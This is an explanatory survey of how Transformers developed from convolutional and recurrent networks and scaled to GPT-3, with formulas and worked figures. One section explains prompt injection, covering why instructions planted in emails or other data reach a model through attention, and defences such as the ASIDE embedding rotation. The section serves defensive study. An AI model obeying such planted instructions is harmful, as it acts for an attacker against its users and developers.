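# The Scaling of Transformer Models in Vision and Language and the Rise of Adversarial Concerns

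## Convolutional and recurrent networks before the Transformer

Researchers introduced the Transformer, a neural network architecture, in 2017 for machine translation. Within a few years it had replaced older designs for most text tasks, and from 2020 it took over many image tasks. Developers found they could keep making it larger, and the biggest models grew from tens of millions of parameters to hundreds of billions. As these models moved from laboratories into products, researchers who study how people can deliberately make neural networks fail had much more to worry about.

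Before 2017, researchers mostly used convolutional networks for images and recurrent networks for text. Engineers could enlarge both up to a point, and the limits they ran into explain much of the Transformer's design.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a long formula that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or a list of numbers representing a word, into output numbers. It consists of layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple nonlinear function between layers. The multipliers are the network's parameters, or weights. Training is an automatic search for weights that give good outputs.

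That search needs a measure of how bad an output is, which is the loss. A simple one is half the squared difference between the right answer $y$ and the network's answer $\hat y$:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - \hat y)^2$$

When the network has to choose among labels or words, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right choice. A probability of 0.5 then costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope gives the change in the loss for a small change in that parameter. A training step moves every parameter a little way against its slope:

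$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. For example, a network with a single weight, $\hat y = wx$, might have $w = 2$, an input of 3 and a correct answer of 9. The output is 6, the loss is 4.5 and the slope is −9. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight rises to 2.09 and the loss drops to about 3.7. Real training repeats this process on small batches of examples, updating millions of weights at once. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers. *The Evolution of Deep Learning* (2026), a historical survey, dates the method to 1986.

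A person who has a network's parameters, which hold everything it has learned, has white-box access. They can run the model, read any intermediate value and compute gradients, including the gradient with respect to the input. A person who can only send inputs and see outputs, as with a model behind a web service, has black-box access. The distinction is important for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters on purpose to make a model err.

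Developers can train a network on a large general dataset (pre-training) and then continue training it on a smaller dataset for a specific task (fine-tuning), instead of starting from nothing each time. Vision researchers had done this for years with labelled photographs, but people have to write the labels, and the cost limits how far the method can scale. Self-supervised learning avoids this cost by taking the answers from the data. For example, a network can be trained to predict a word hidden from a sentence, where the hidden word is the correct answer.

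In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Their examples include GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and other systems are built on it. They stress that every system adapted from a flawed model inherits its flaws.

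### Convolution and weight sharing

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If the first layer of a network has 1,000 units, and each unit has its own weight for each of those numbers, that layer alone needs about 150 million weights. Most of them would be redundant, because an edge in the top left corner looks much like an edge in the bottom right, yet the network would have to learn to detect the two separately.

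A convolutional layer uses small filters. A filter covers a window of, for example, 3 by 3 pixels, multiplies the numbers in it by its weights and adds up the results. It then slides to the next position and repeats this with the same weights. Each filter produces a map of how strongly one pattern appears at each place, and the next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of maps, or channels. With 64 input channels, a 3 by 3 filter has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. To produce 64 output channels, the layer needs 64 such filters, or 36,864 weights. The number of weights doesn't depend on the size of the image, although a larger image takes more computation.

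The saving depends on two assumptions that are mostly true of photographs: that neighbouring pixels are related, and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

Convolutional networks go back to the 1980s, but AlexNet won over the field in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes the network, which had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web images. In that year's ImageNet contest, the right label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

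The distribution of those 60 million parameters shows how thrifty convolution is. Adding up the filter sizes in the reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives about 2.3 million weights for the five convolutional layers together, or 4% of the total. Nearly all the rest sit in three fully connected layers at the end. Yet when the authors removed any one of the convolutional layers, the results got worse. (They put each of these layers at no more than 1% of the parameters. The third works out closer to 1.5%, but the point stands.)

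Training AlexNet, a convolutional network that classifies images, took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications at the same time. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks," which introduced the network in 2012, five years before the Transformer, says that its size was limited mainly by memory and by how long the researchers were willing to wait for training. It adds that faster chips and bigger datasets would improve the results without any new idea.

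Deeper convolutional networks needed a new idea to train well. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) compared plain convolutional networks of 18 and 34 layers. The deeper network did worse: its first guess was wrong on 28.5% of ImageNet validation images, against 27.9% for the 18-layer network. It also did worse on its training images, so the problem wasn't overfitting, in which a network memorises its training set and fails on new images. This is odd because a 34-layer network could match the 18-layer one by copying its layers and passing the signal unchanged through the other 16, but training didn't find that solution.

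Their remedy was to add the input of each small group of layers to its output,

$$y = F(x) + x$$

so that passing the signal through unchanged only requires pushing $F$ towards zero. With these shortcuts the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer one stayed where it was. He and colleagues went on to 152 layers, and a combination of six such residual networks, or ResNets, won the 2015 contest with a top-five error of 3.57%. The popular 50-layer version has about 25 million parameters, according to Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*. That is less than half of AlexNet's count, with six times as many layers.

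The reason the plain networks failed is less clear than later accounts suggest. He and colleagues checked the gradients, found them healthy, and thought it unlikely that the failure came from gradients shrinking on their way back through the layers, but they left the cause open. *The Evolution of Deep Learning* nevertheless gives shrinking gradients as the cause.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" also reported a case in which a much larger network did worse. On CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 small training images, a network with 1,202 layers and 19.4 million parameters fitted the training images almost perfectly but misclassified 7.93% of the test images. A network with 110 layers and 1.7 million parameters misclassified 6.43% in its best run. The paper attributed the larger network's worse result to overfitting on a dataset too small for its size.

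### Recurrence and the fading signal

Sentences vary in length, and the order of the words matters. A recurrent network handles both by reading one word at a time and keeping a state, a list of numbers that stands for what it has read so far. Each new state comes from the previous state and the next word:

$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

In the simplest version, $f$ multiplies the word $x_t$ by one table of weights and the old state $h_{t-1}$ by another, adds the results, and squashes each number into a fixed range. The network uses the same two tables at every word, just as a convolution uses the same weights at every position in an image, so a longer sentence needs no extra parameters.

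A recurrent network takes longer on longer sentences because it must compute its states in order. A sentence of 50 words takes 50 consecutive steps, no matter how many processors are free. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), a tutorial on matching words between languages, traces this to the nonlinear function $f$ applied at each step. If $f$ were linear, one could regroup the multiplications and do many of them in parallel, but the nonlinearity generally prevents this. Engineers can still process many sentences at once, but *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer, points out that memory limits this for long sequences, where parallel work would help most.

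The other limit is that recurrent networks are hard to train on long-range dependencies. If the right prediction at word 101 depends on word 1, the gradient must pass back through 100 steps for the network to learn this, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, the gradient shrinks to $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, of its original size. If it is 1.1, the gradient grows nearly 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable.

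*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1996) explains why the training signal usually fades. Along any one path, each step multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope of the squashing function. The slope of the S-shaped logistic function never exceeds 0.25, so the signal shrinks at any step where the weight is below 4 in size. Larger weights tend not to help, because they push the function into its nearly flat region, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it amplifies the signals from nearby words as much as those from distant ones.

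Their repair, the LSTM (for "long short-term memory"), was a memory cell connected to itself with a weight of exactly 1. The cell carries its content $s$ forward and only adds to it:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the candidate new content and $i_t$ is the input gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. During backpropagation, the gradient along the cell is multiplied by 1 at each step, so after 100 steps the factor is still $1^{100} = 1$. Without the input gate, the same incoming weight would have to both store a useful word and keep later words from overwriting it. A second gate, on the output, controls when the cell's content reaches the rest of the network. Networks with this design could be trained on test problems with gaps of more than 1,000 steps. The journal version followed in 1997, and LSTMs and their relatives became the standard tool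 for sequences.

The LSTM did not improve speed, though. Its gates at each step depend on the outputs of the previous step, so the network still has to process a sentence in order.

### Attention as an addition to a recurrent translator

By 2014 several groups were building translation systems from two recurrent networks. An encoder read the source sentence and compressed it into a single list of numbers, and a decoder wrote the translation from that list. The list was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty, and translation quality dropped quickly as sentences grew longer.

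Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed-length list was the bottleneck. They kept the encoder's state at every source word, $h_1$ to $h_T$, and had the decoder build a fresh mixture of them for each word it wrote. Before writing word $i$, a small network compares the decoder's current state with each $h_j$ and gives a score $e_{ij}$. The scores then become weights that sum to 1, and the mixture $c_i$ is the weighted sum:

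$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

In attention, three source words with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Every operation is smooth, so gradients pass through, and the scoring network learns from the translations alone which source words matter for which target words.

"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" tested attention on English-to-French translation, with 348 million words of training text. It used BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the one without attention scored 17.82 and the one with attention scored 26.75. An attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words still scored 21.50. Some of the gain may have come from the attention model's encoder, which read each sentence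 in both directions and had twice as many units. It is harder to explain in this way why the score of the model without attention fell steeply on long sentences, while the attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words held steady at 50 words and beyond.

One example is an English sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The plain model's French translation said that this depended on "his state of health", while the attention model translated it correctly. An older statistical system still did better on the full test set, scoring 33.30 against 28.45 for the longest-trained attention model.

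Attention also had a computational drawback, because the model scores every source word against every target word. A pair of 40-word sentences therefore needs 1,600 scores. Bahdanau and colleagues considered this acceptable for translation but a possible obstacle for other tasks.

### What stood in the way of larger models

Attention gave the decoder direct access to any source word, but the encoder and decoder were both still recurrent. Two source words could affect each other only through the states between them, and states still had to be computed one at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* reports that, up to 2017, attention was used with a recurrent network in all but a few cases.

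Recurrent networks' sequential processing became a greater limitation each year as GPUs improved. Bommasani and colleagues estimated that GPU throughput and memory grew tenfold in the four years before 2021. GPUs get their speed from running many computations in parallel, which is little use to a recurrent network because each step has to wait for the previous one. Far more text was available than a recurrent network could process in a reasonable time.

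Unlike recurrent networks, convolutional networks can process every position of an input simultaneously, but they need many layers to connect distant positions. With 3 by 3 filters alone, two pixels 100 positions apart first influence a common unit after about 50 layers. AlexNet and the ResNets shorten the distance by downsampling their feature maps, but this loses spatial detail. The assumption that neighbouring positions are related also suits photographs better than sentences, where a verb may depend on a noun thirty words earlier.

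A successor therefore had to connect distant positions directly, as attention did, compute all positions at once, as convolution did, and remain trainable with many layers. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" proposed keeping attention and removing recurrence.

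## How the Transformer works and why it could grow

Eight researchers working at Google introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They kept the encoder and decoder of earlier recurrent translators but built each from a stack of six layers. In every layer, attention moves information between words, and a small feed-forward network then processes each word separately.

### From text to vectors

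A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. For English and German, the team used one shared list of about 37,000 tokens. The model then looks up each token of the sentence in the embedding, a table of parameters with a row of 512 numbers for every token on the list. The length of a row, 512 here, is the model's width, $d$. The same token always gets the same row, so "bank" starts with the same 512 numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, and only the later layers can separate the two meanings.

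Attention by itself takes no account of word order: "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give each word the same result. The team therefore added to each row a second vector that depends only on the position $p$ in the sentence:

$$PE_{p,2i} = \sin\!\left(\frac{p}{10000^{2i/d}}\right), \qquad PE_{p,2i+1} = \cos\!\left(\frac{p}{10000^{2i/d}}\right)$$

Each pair of entries in a position vector follows its own wave. The fastest wave repeats about every 6 positions and the slowest about every 60,000, so every position gets a distinct pattern. The team hoped the waves would help the model handle sentences longer than any in training. Position vectors learned from the data scored almost the same (25.7 BLEU against 25.8).

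### One attention step in numbers

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three tables of weights, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To score how much token A should take from token B, it computes the dot product of A's query and B's key, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Softmax, the exponential formula that Bahdanau and colleagues used in their translator, turns A's scores into weights that sum to 1. A's output is the weighted sum of all the values. With the queries, keys and values of a whole sentence stacked into the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the operation is

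$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key. This is self-attention when $Q$, $K$ and $V$ all come from the same sentence.

In the team's model $d_k$ is 64, so the formula divides every score by 8. Suppose one token's query has dot products of 16, 8 and 0 with the keys of three tokens. The scaled scores are then 2, 1 and 0, the same as in the earlier translation example, and softmax again gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values were (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5), the output would be

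$$0.67\,(10,0) + 0.24\,(0,10) + 0.09\,(5,5) \approx (7.1,\ 2.9)$$

Without the division, the weights would be 0.9997, 0.0003 and practically zero. Softmax is almost flat there, so the gradients nearly vanish. Long vectors also tend to produce large dot products. If the entries are independent with a variance of 1, a dot product of 64 terms has a standard deviation of 8. The team suspected that this was why unscaled dot products had done badly in earlier work. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ cancels the effect of vector length.

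Unlike a convolution's weights, attention weights depend on the input, so the same layer can connect a verb to its neighbour in one sentence and to a distant word in another.

A single set of weights blends everything into one average, so each layer runs eight attention operations, or heads, side by side. Every head has its own query, key and value tables and works with vectors of 64 numbers. The layer joins the eight outputs back into a vector of 512 numbers and multiplies it by a fourth table. With the amount of computation held roughly constant, a model with one head scored 24.9 BLEU, one with eight scored 25.8 and one with thirty-two scored 25.4. In the published examples, several heads in the fifth encoder layer linked "making" to the distant words "more difficult". These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how regularly heads divide the work this way.

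### The rest of the layer and the two halves

After attention, the feed-forward network expands each token's 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the result back to 512:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\ xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

It uses the same weights at every position and doesn't mix positions.

The attention and feed-forward steps both have a shortcut like those in He and colleagues' ResNets. Layer normalisation then rescales each token's numbers to a common mean and spread, which keeps them from growing or shrinking as they pass through the stack. In later code, the normalisation comes at the start of each step. Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) found in *The Best of Both Worlds* that the order of these operations was very important to the model's performance.

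In the encoder, each token can attend to every other token, before or after it. The decoder must not use tokens that come later in the output, so a mask sets their scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. Each decoder layer also has a second attention step, which takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output. This step serves the same purpose as attention in the older recurrent translators. After the last decoder layer, a matrix multiplication produces a score for each of the 37,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

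Later developers often kept only the encoder or only the decoder. BERT, a text model from Google, and the Vision Transformers are encoders, while the GPT models are decoders without the second attention step. The distinction is still changing. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer language model split into a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder, both of which use the mask.

### The translation results

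The team trained a base model with 65 million parameters and a big one with 213 million. The table compares them with GNMT, Google's recurrent translation system, and ConvS2S, a convolutional one. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained models.

| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training FLOPs, German | Training FLOPs, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
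| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On German, the base model beat every earlier system after 12 hours on eight GPUs, at about a third of the cost of ConvS2S. The big model needed three and a half days, which was no cheaper than GNMT. On French the pattern was the reverse: the base model lost to both older systems, and the big one beat them at about a sixth of the cost. The French score is also slightly uncertain, because the abstract and results table of *Attention Is All You Need* give 41.8 and the running text gives 41.0. The lower figure would still beat any earlier single model, though not the ConvS2S ensemble. (The costs are estimates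 from training time, the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each GPU.)

A good part of the Transformer's improvement in quality seems to have come from techniques that also worked in a recurrent network. Chen and colleagues, also at Google, added several of the Transformer's accompanying techniques, including multiple attention heads and layer normalisation, to the older recurrent design. In their own setup, the upgraded recurrent network scored 28.49 on German against 27.94 for the big Transformer, and 41.00 against 40.73 on French.

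The recurrent network was still slower, processing 30 training examples a second on each GPU compared with 50 for the big Transformer, even though it needed slightly fewer arithmetic operations per example. Chen and colleagues compensated by training the recurrent network on 32 GPUs instead of 16.

### Why it could grow

Those two speeds point to the Transformer's main practical advantage, which is that it can process all positions of a training text at once. During training the correct translation is already available. The decoder receives all of it, shifted by one place, and the mask hides from each position the words that come after. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore gives 1,000 next-token predictions, each with its own loss, in a single pass. A recurrent layer would need 1,000 consecutive steps. (When the finished model writes new text, it still has to produce one token at a time.)

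The Transformer's gain over recurrent networks comes mostly from doing the arithmetic in parallel. The usual comparison of operation counts is somewhat biased toward attention. *Attention Is All You Need* gives the number of operations as proportional to $n^2 d$ for a self-attention layer and $n d^2$ for a recurrent layer, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the width. For 50 tokens and a width of 512, these are 1.3 million and 13 million. But the self-attention figure omits the layer's four multiplications by weight matrices, each of which also takes $n d^2$ operations.

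Direct connections between distant words also matter. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same web text, in stretches of 1,024 tokens. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a stretch as well as Transformers of equal size, but did worse on later tokens, which had more text before them.

The Transformer's computation also suits GPUs. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) profiled one layer of BERT during training and found that matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the time. The GPU spent the rest of the time on steps such as softmax and normalisation, which need little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic. Widening a model should increase the share of time spent on matrix multiplication, because the multiplications by weight tables grow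 with the square of the width, while normalisation grows only in proportion to it.

Matrix multiplication is also easy to divide among chips. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) gave each chip a block of rows or columns from a weight table, and the chips exchanged results while still calculating. Their model, ViT-22B, used 54.9% of the chips' theoretical peak. A Vision Transformer of 3.9 billion parameters, which they had not split this way, used 44.0% on the same hardware.

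### Counting the parameters

Enlarging a Transformer mostly means changing two numbers, the width and the number of layers, since every layer has the same design. A layer of width $d$ contains:

- the query, key and value tables, each $d$ by $d$: $3d^2$ weights
- the table that combines the heads: $d^2$ weights
- the two feed-forward tables, $d$ by $4d$ and $4d$ by $d$: $8d^2$ weights

That makes $12d^2$. The number of heads doesn't matter, because eight tables of 512 by 64 hold as many weights as one of 512 by 512. For a model with $L$ layers,

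$$N \approx 12\,L\,d^2$$

so doubling the layers doubles the model and doubling the width quadruples it. Kaplan and colleagues use this count, which excludes the embedding and minor terms.

GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The formula gives $12 \times 96 \times 12{,}288^2 \approx 173.9$ billion parameters, close to the published total of 175.0 billion. ViT-22B has 48 layers of width 6,144, for which the formula gives 21,743 million parameters, matching the published figure to the nearest million. The 2017 translation model has an extra attention step in each decoder layer, which adds $4d^2$ parameters per layer. Including those parameters and the embedding, the total for the big version is about 214 million, against a reported 213 million.

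The factor of 12 depends on the feed-forward network being four times as wide as the rest of the layer. In the 3.9-billion-parameter Vision Transformer that Djolonga and colleagues used for comparison, that network is more than eight times as wide, so the formula would give only 2.2 billion parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that a model's shape matters much less than its total size. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. Engineers were therefore largely free to choose the shape that ran best on their chips. Training can still become unstable at some sizes, and Djolonga and colleagues had to modify the layer to prevent this.

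The parameter count $N$ also determines how much computation the model needs. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes about $2N$ operations per token. The backward pass takes about twice as many, which brings training to roughly $6N$ operations per token.

### The cost of long inputs

For a text of $n$ tokens, self-attention computes $n^2$ scores, the entries of $QK^T$, for each head in each layer. That is a million scores for 1,000 tokens and a trillion for a million tokens.

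For a long time this was a minor expense. On Kaplan and colleagues' count, the part of the cost that depends on the length of the text adds about $2nd$ operations per token and layer, while the weight tables need $24d^2$. The ratio is

$$\frac{2nd}{24d^2} = \frac{n}{12d}$$

With a width of 1,600 and 1,024 tokens, the quadratic part of attention takes about 5% as much computation as the rest of the model. This percentage falls as the model gets wider, and at GPT-3's width the two amounts become equal only at about 147,000 tokens. Quadratic scaling therefore did little to hold back the growth in parameters. It became a serious problem when developers wanted models to process whole books or large collections of code. At a million tokens and GPT-3's width, the quadratic part would take nearly seven times as much computation as everything else.

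Memory is a related problem. FlashAttention, a widely used implementation of attention, avoids storing all the scores at once, so peak memory grows only in proportion to the length of the text. However, *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) notes that computation remains quadratic. While generating text, a model also has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which take up more memory with each new token.

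One solution is to drop the softmax. Without it, the matrix products can be regrouped, so $(QK^T)V$ equals $Q(K^TV)$, and $K^TV$ is a table whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. The model can update this table one token at a time, so computation grows linearly with length. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes this family of methods, called linear attention, as compressing the history into a state of fixed size. Recurrent networks did something similar, and linear attention shares their difficulty in retrieving details from far back in the text. Many developers now compromise. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), recent models such as Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Kimi-K3 keep full attention in a minority of layers and use linear attention, or attention to nearby tokens only, in the others.

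The Chinese company DeepSeek took a different approach in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), whose larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters and accepts a million tokens. It merges the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens into fewer entries. DeepSeek reports that, at a million tokens, the model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the memory for keys and values that its predecessor needed. The company still describes the design as a Transformer.

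### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, so if a developer's program sends the instruction "summarise this email" followed by the email, both are part of the same sequence. The word "delete" has the same embedding in the instruction as in the email, and the position vectors encode only a token's place in the sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that the model only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction between data and instructions.

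Developers do mark the boundary, with a sentence in the prompt or with special tokens, but these marks are themselves tokens in the same list. The model has to learn from training that text on one side of a mark is to be obeyed and text on the other side isn't. Attention doesn't enforce the difference. A token's output is a sum over all the tokens it may draw on, which one can split by origin:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{instructions}} \alpha_j v_j \;+ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{data}} \alpha_j v_j$$

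Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight of token $j$ and $v_j$ is its value. Softmax gives every unmasked token a positive weight, so the email always contributes to the computation of the model's reply. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model will read.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that such models can never guarantee a perfect separation of instructions from data. Their argument is solid for the embedding, where a word has the same vector in an instruction as in data. In the deeper layers, each vector also carries information about its context, and they assume, without proof, that instructions and data overlap there. Their result also doesn't apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, block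 attention between the two kinds of text, or leave decisions about actions to a program outside the model.

A model's architecture can also mark which tokens are data. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotate the embedding of every data token by a fixed 90 degrees, turning each pair of numbers $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$, so that "delete" in an email no longer has the same vector as "delete" in an instruction. This adds no parameters, but the surrounding software has to track which tokens are data. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 13 billion parameters with and without the rotation, then measured how reliably each model carried out a stray command among the instructions and ignored the same command in the data. The models with the rotation scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than ordinary models that had only markers and a prompt. The separation was still incomplete. On one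 set of injection attacks, the average success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1%.

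## Language models from GPT to trillions of parameters

A language model reads instructions and data as one sequence, so a user can give it a new task by describing the task in the text. The earliest Transformer language models could do little with such descriptions. Models improved at this between 2018 and 2020, as OpenAI and Google made them more than a thousand times larger and trained them on more of the web.

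### Pre-training, with and without fine-tuning

OpenAI's GPT, from 2018, was a Transformer decoder with 12 layers and about 100 million parameters. OpenAI pre-trained it on a collection of books to predict each token from the tokens before it. The loss is the usual negative log-probability, averaged over the $T$ tokens of a text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

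*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) calls this a sensible way to pre-train a decoder. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT on labelled examples for each task. The advance was using one network design for all the tasks, where researchers had previously built a specialized one for each.

Google's BERT followed later that year, with about 300 million parameters in its larger version and training text from Wikipedia as well as books. BERT is an encoder, so its input already includes the next word and predicting it would be pointless. Google instead hid some of the tokens and trained BERT to restore them. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) added a single output layer for each task, fine-tuned the model and got the best results to date on eleven tasks. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, they raised the top score by 7.7 points to 80.5. But every new task still needed its own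 labelled dataset, usually with thousands of examples.

GPT-2 (2019) returned to next-token prediction, with 1.5 billion parameters. It was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). OpenAI collected the text from web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts. It released the model in stages because it feared misuse. OpenAI also tested GPT-2 without fine-tuning, by writing the task into the input. The model could do the tasks but performed poorly. It answered 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, and scored more than 35 points below the best systems of 2020 on CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage.

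Google's T5, also from 2019, had up to 11 billion parameters and kept both the encoder and the decoder. Google trained it to fill in stretches of missing text in C4, a cleaned-up collection of web pages. Google also turned every task into text, so T5 classified a review by writing out the word for the class. After fine-tuning, the largest T5 answered 50.1% of the quiz questions in TriviaQA without access to outside sources, which showed that such a model can store many facts in its weights.

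### Loss as a power of size

By 2020 larger models had done better several times in a row. Kaplan and colleagues measured how regular the improvement was. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, leaving out the embeddings, and found that the loss on new text followed a power law:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

Increasing the parameters $N$ tenfold cuts the predicted loss by about 16%, since $10^{-0.076} \approx 0.84$. With these constants, a model with 1.5 billion parameters has a predicted loss of 2.30, which corresponds to a typical probability of 10% for the correct next token. At 15 billion parameters, the predicted loss is 1.93 and the probability is 14%. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

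This formula holds only if the model has enough text and trains for long enough. Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar laws for the amount of text and computation. Ten times the text cuts the loss by about 20%, and ten times the computation, used optimally, cuts it by about 11%. They saw no sign of the loss levelling off, although they noted that it must do so before reaching zero.

The practical question was how to spend a fixed budget. At $6N$ operations per token, the total for $D$ tokens is

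$$C \approx 6ND$$

and a larger model has to make do with less text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into size, with $N$ growing as $C^{0.73}$ and $D$ as $C^{0.27}$. A tenfold budget would then buy a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd at first, since the loss falls faster with added text than with added parameters. The explanation is that larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

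### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest therefore needed about

$$6 \times (175 \times 10^9) \times (300 \times 10^9) \approx 3 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which OpenAI filtered from 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes. The full dataset held about 500 billion tokens, more than the models used. OpenAI sampled more often from the sources it considered better, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

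OpenAI tested the models without fine-tuning. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, such as a request to translate a word into French. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens the model can read, usually 10 to 100. The weights stay fixed, so the model can only learn from the examples through attention while it processes the prompt. The table shows the 175-billion-parameter model's scores in percent.

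| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions (factual queries) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| RACE-h (high-school reading exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
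| Removing characters inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | – |

The researchers couldn't tell whether the examples teach the model a new task or only help it recognise one that appeared in pre-training. The last row is their best evidence that the model learns from the examples, because text with random punctuation between the letters of each word must be rare on the web. For translation, the model clearly learned the languages in pre-training, so the examples at most help it recognise the request.

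Most scores rose smoothly across GPT-3's eight sizes, and few-shot scores rose faster than zero-shot ones. On LAMBADA, putting fill-in-the-blank examples in the prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised the largest model's by 10. So larger models made better use of their prompts, which matters when someone writes a prompt to cause harm.

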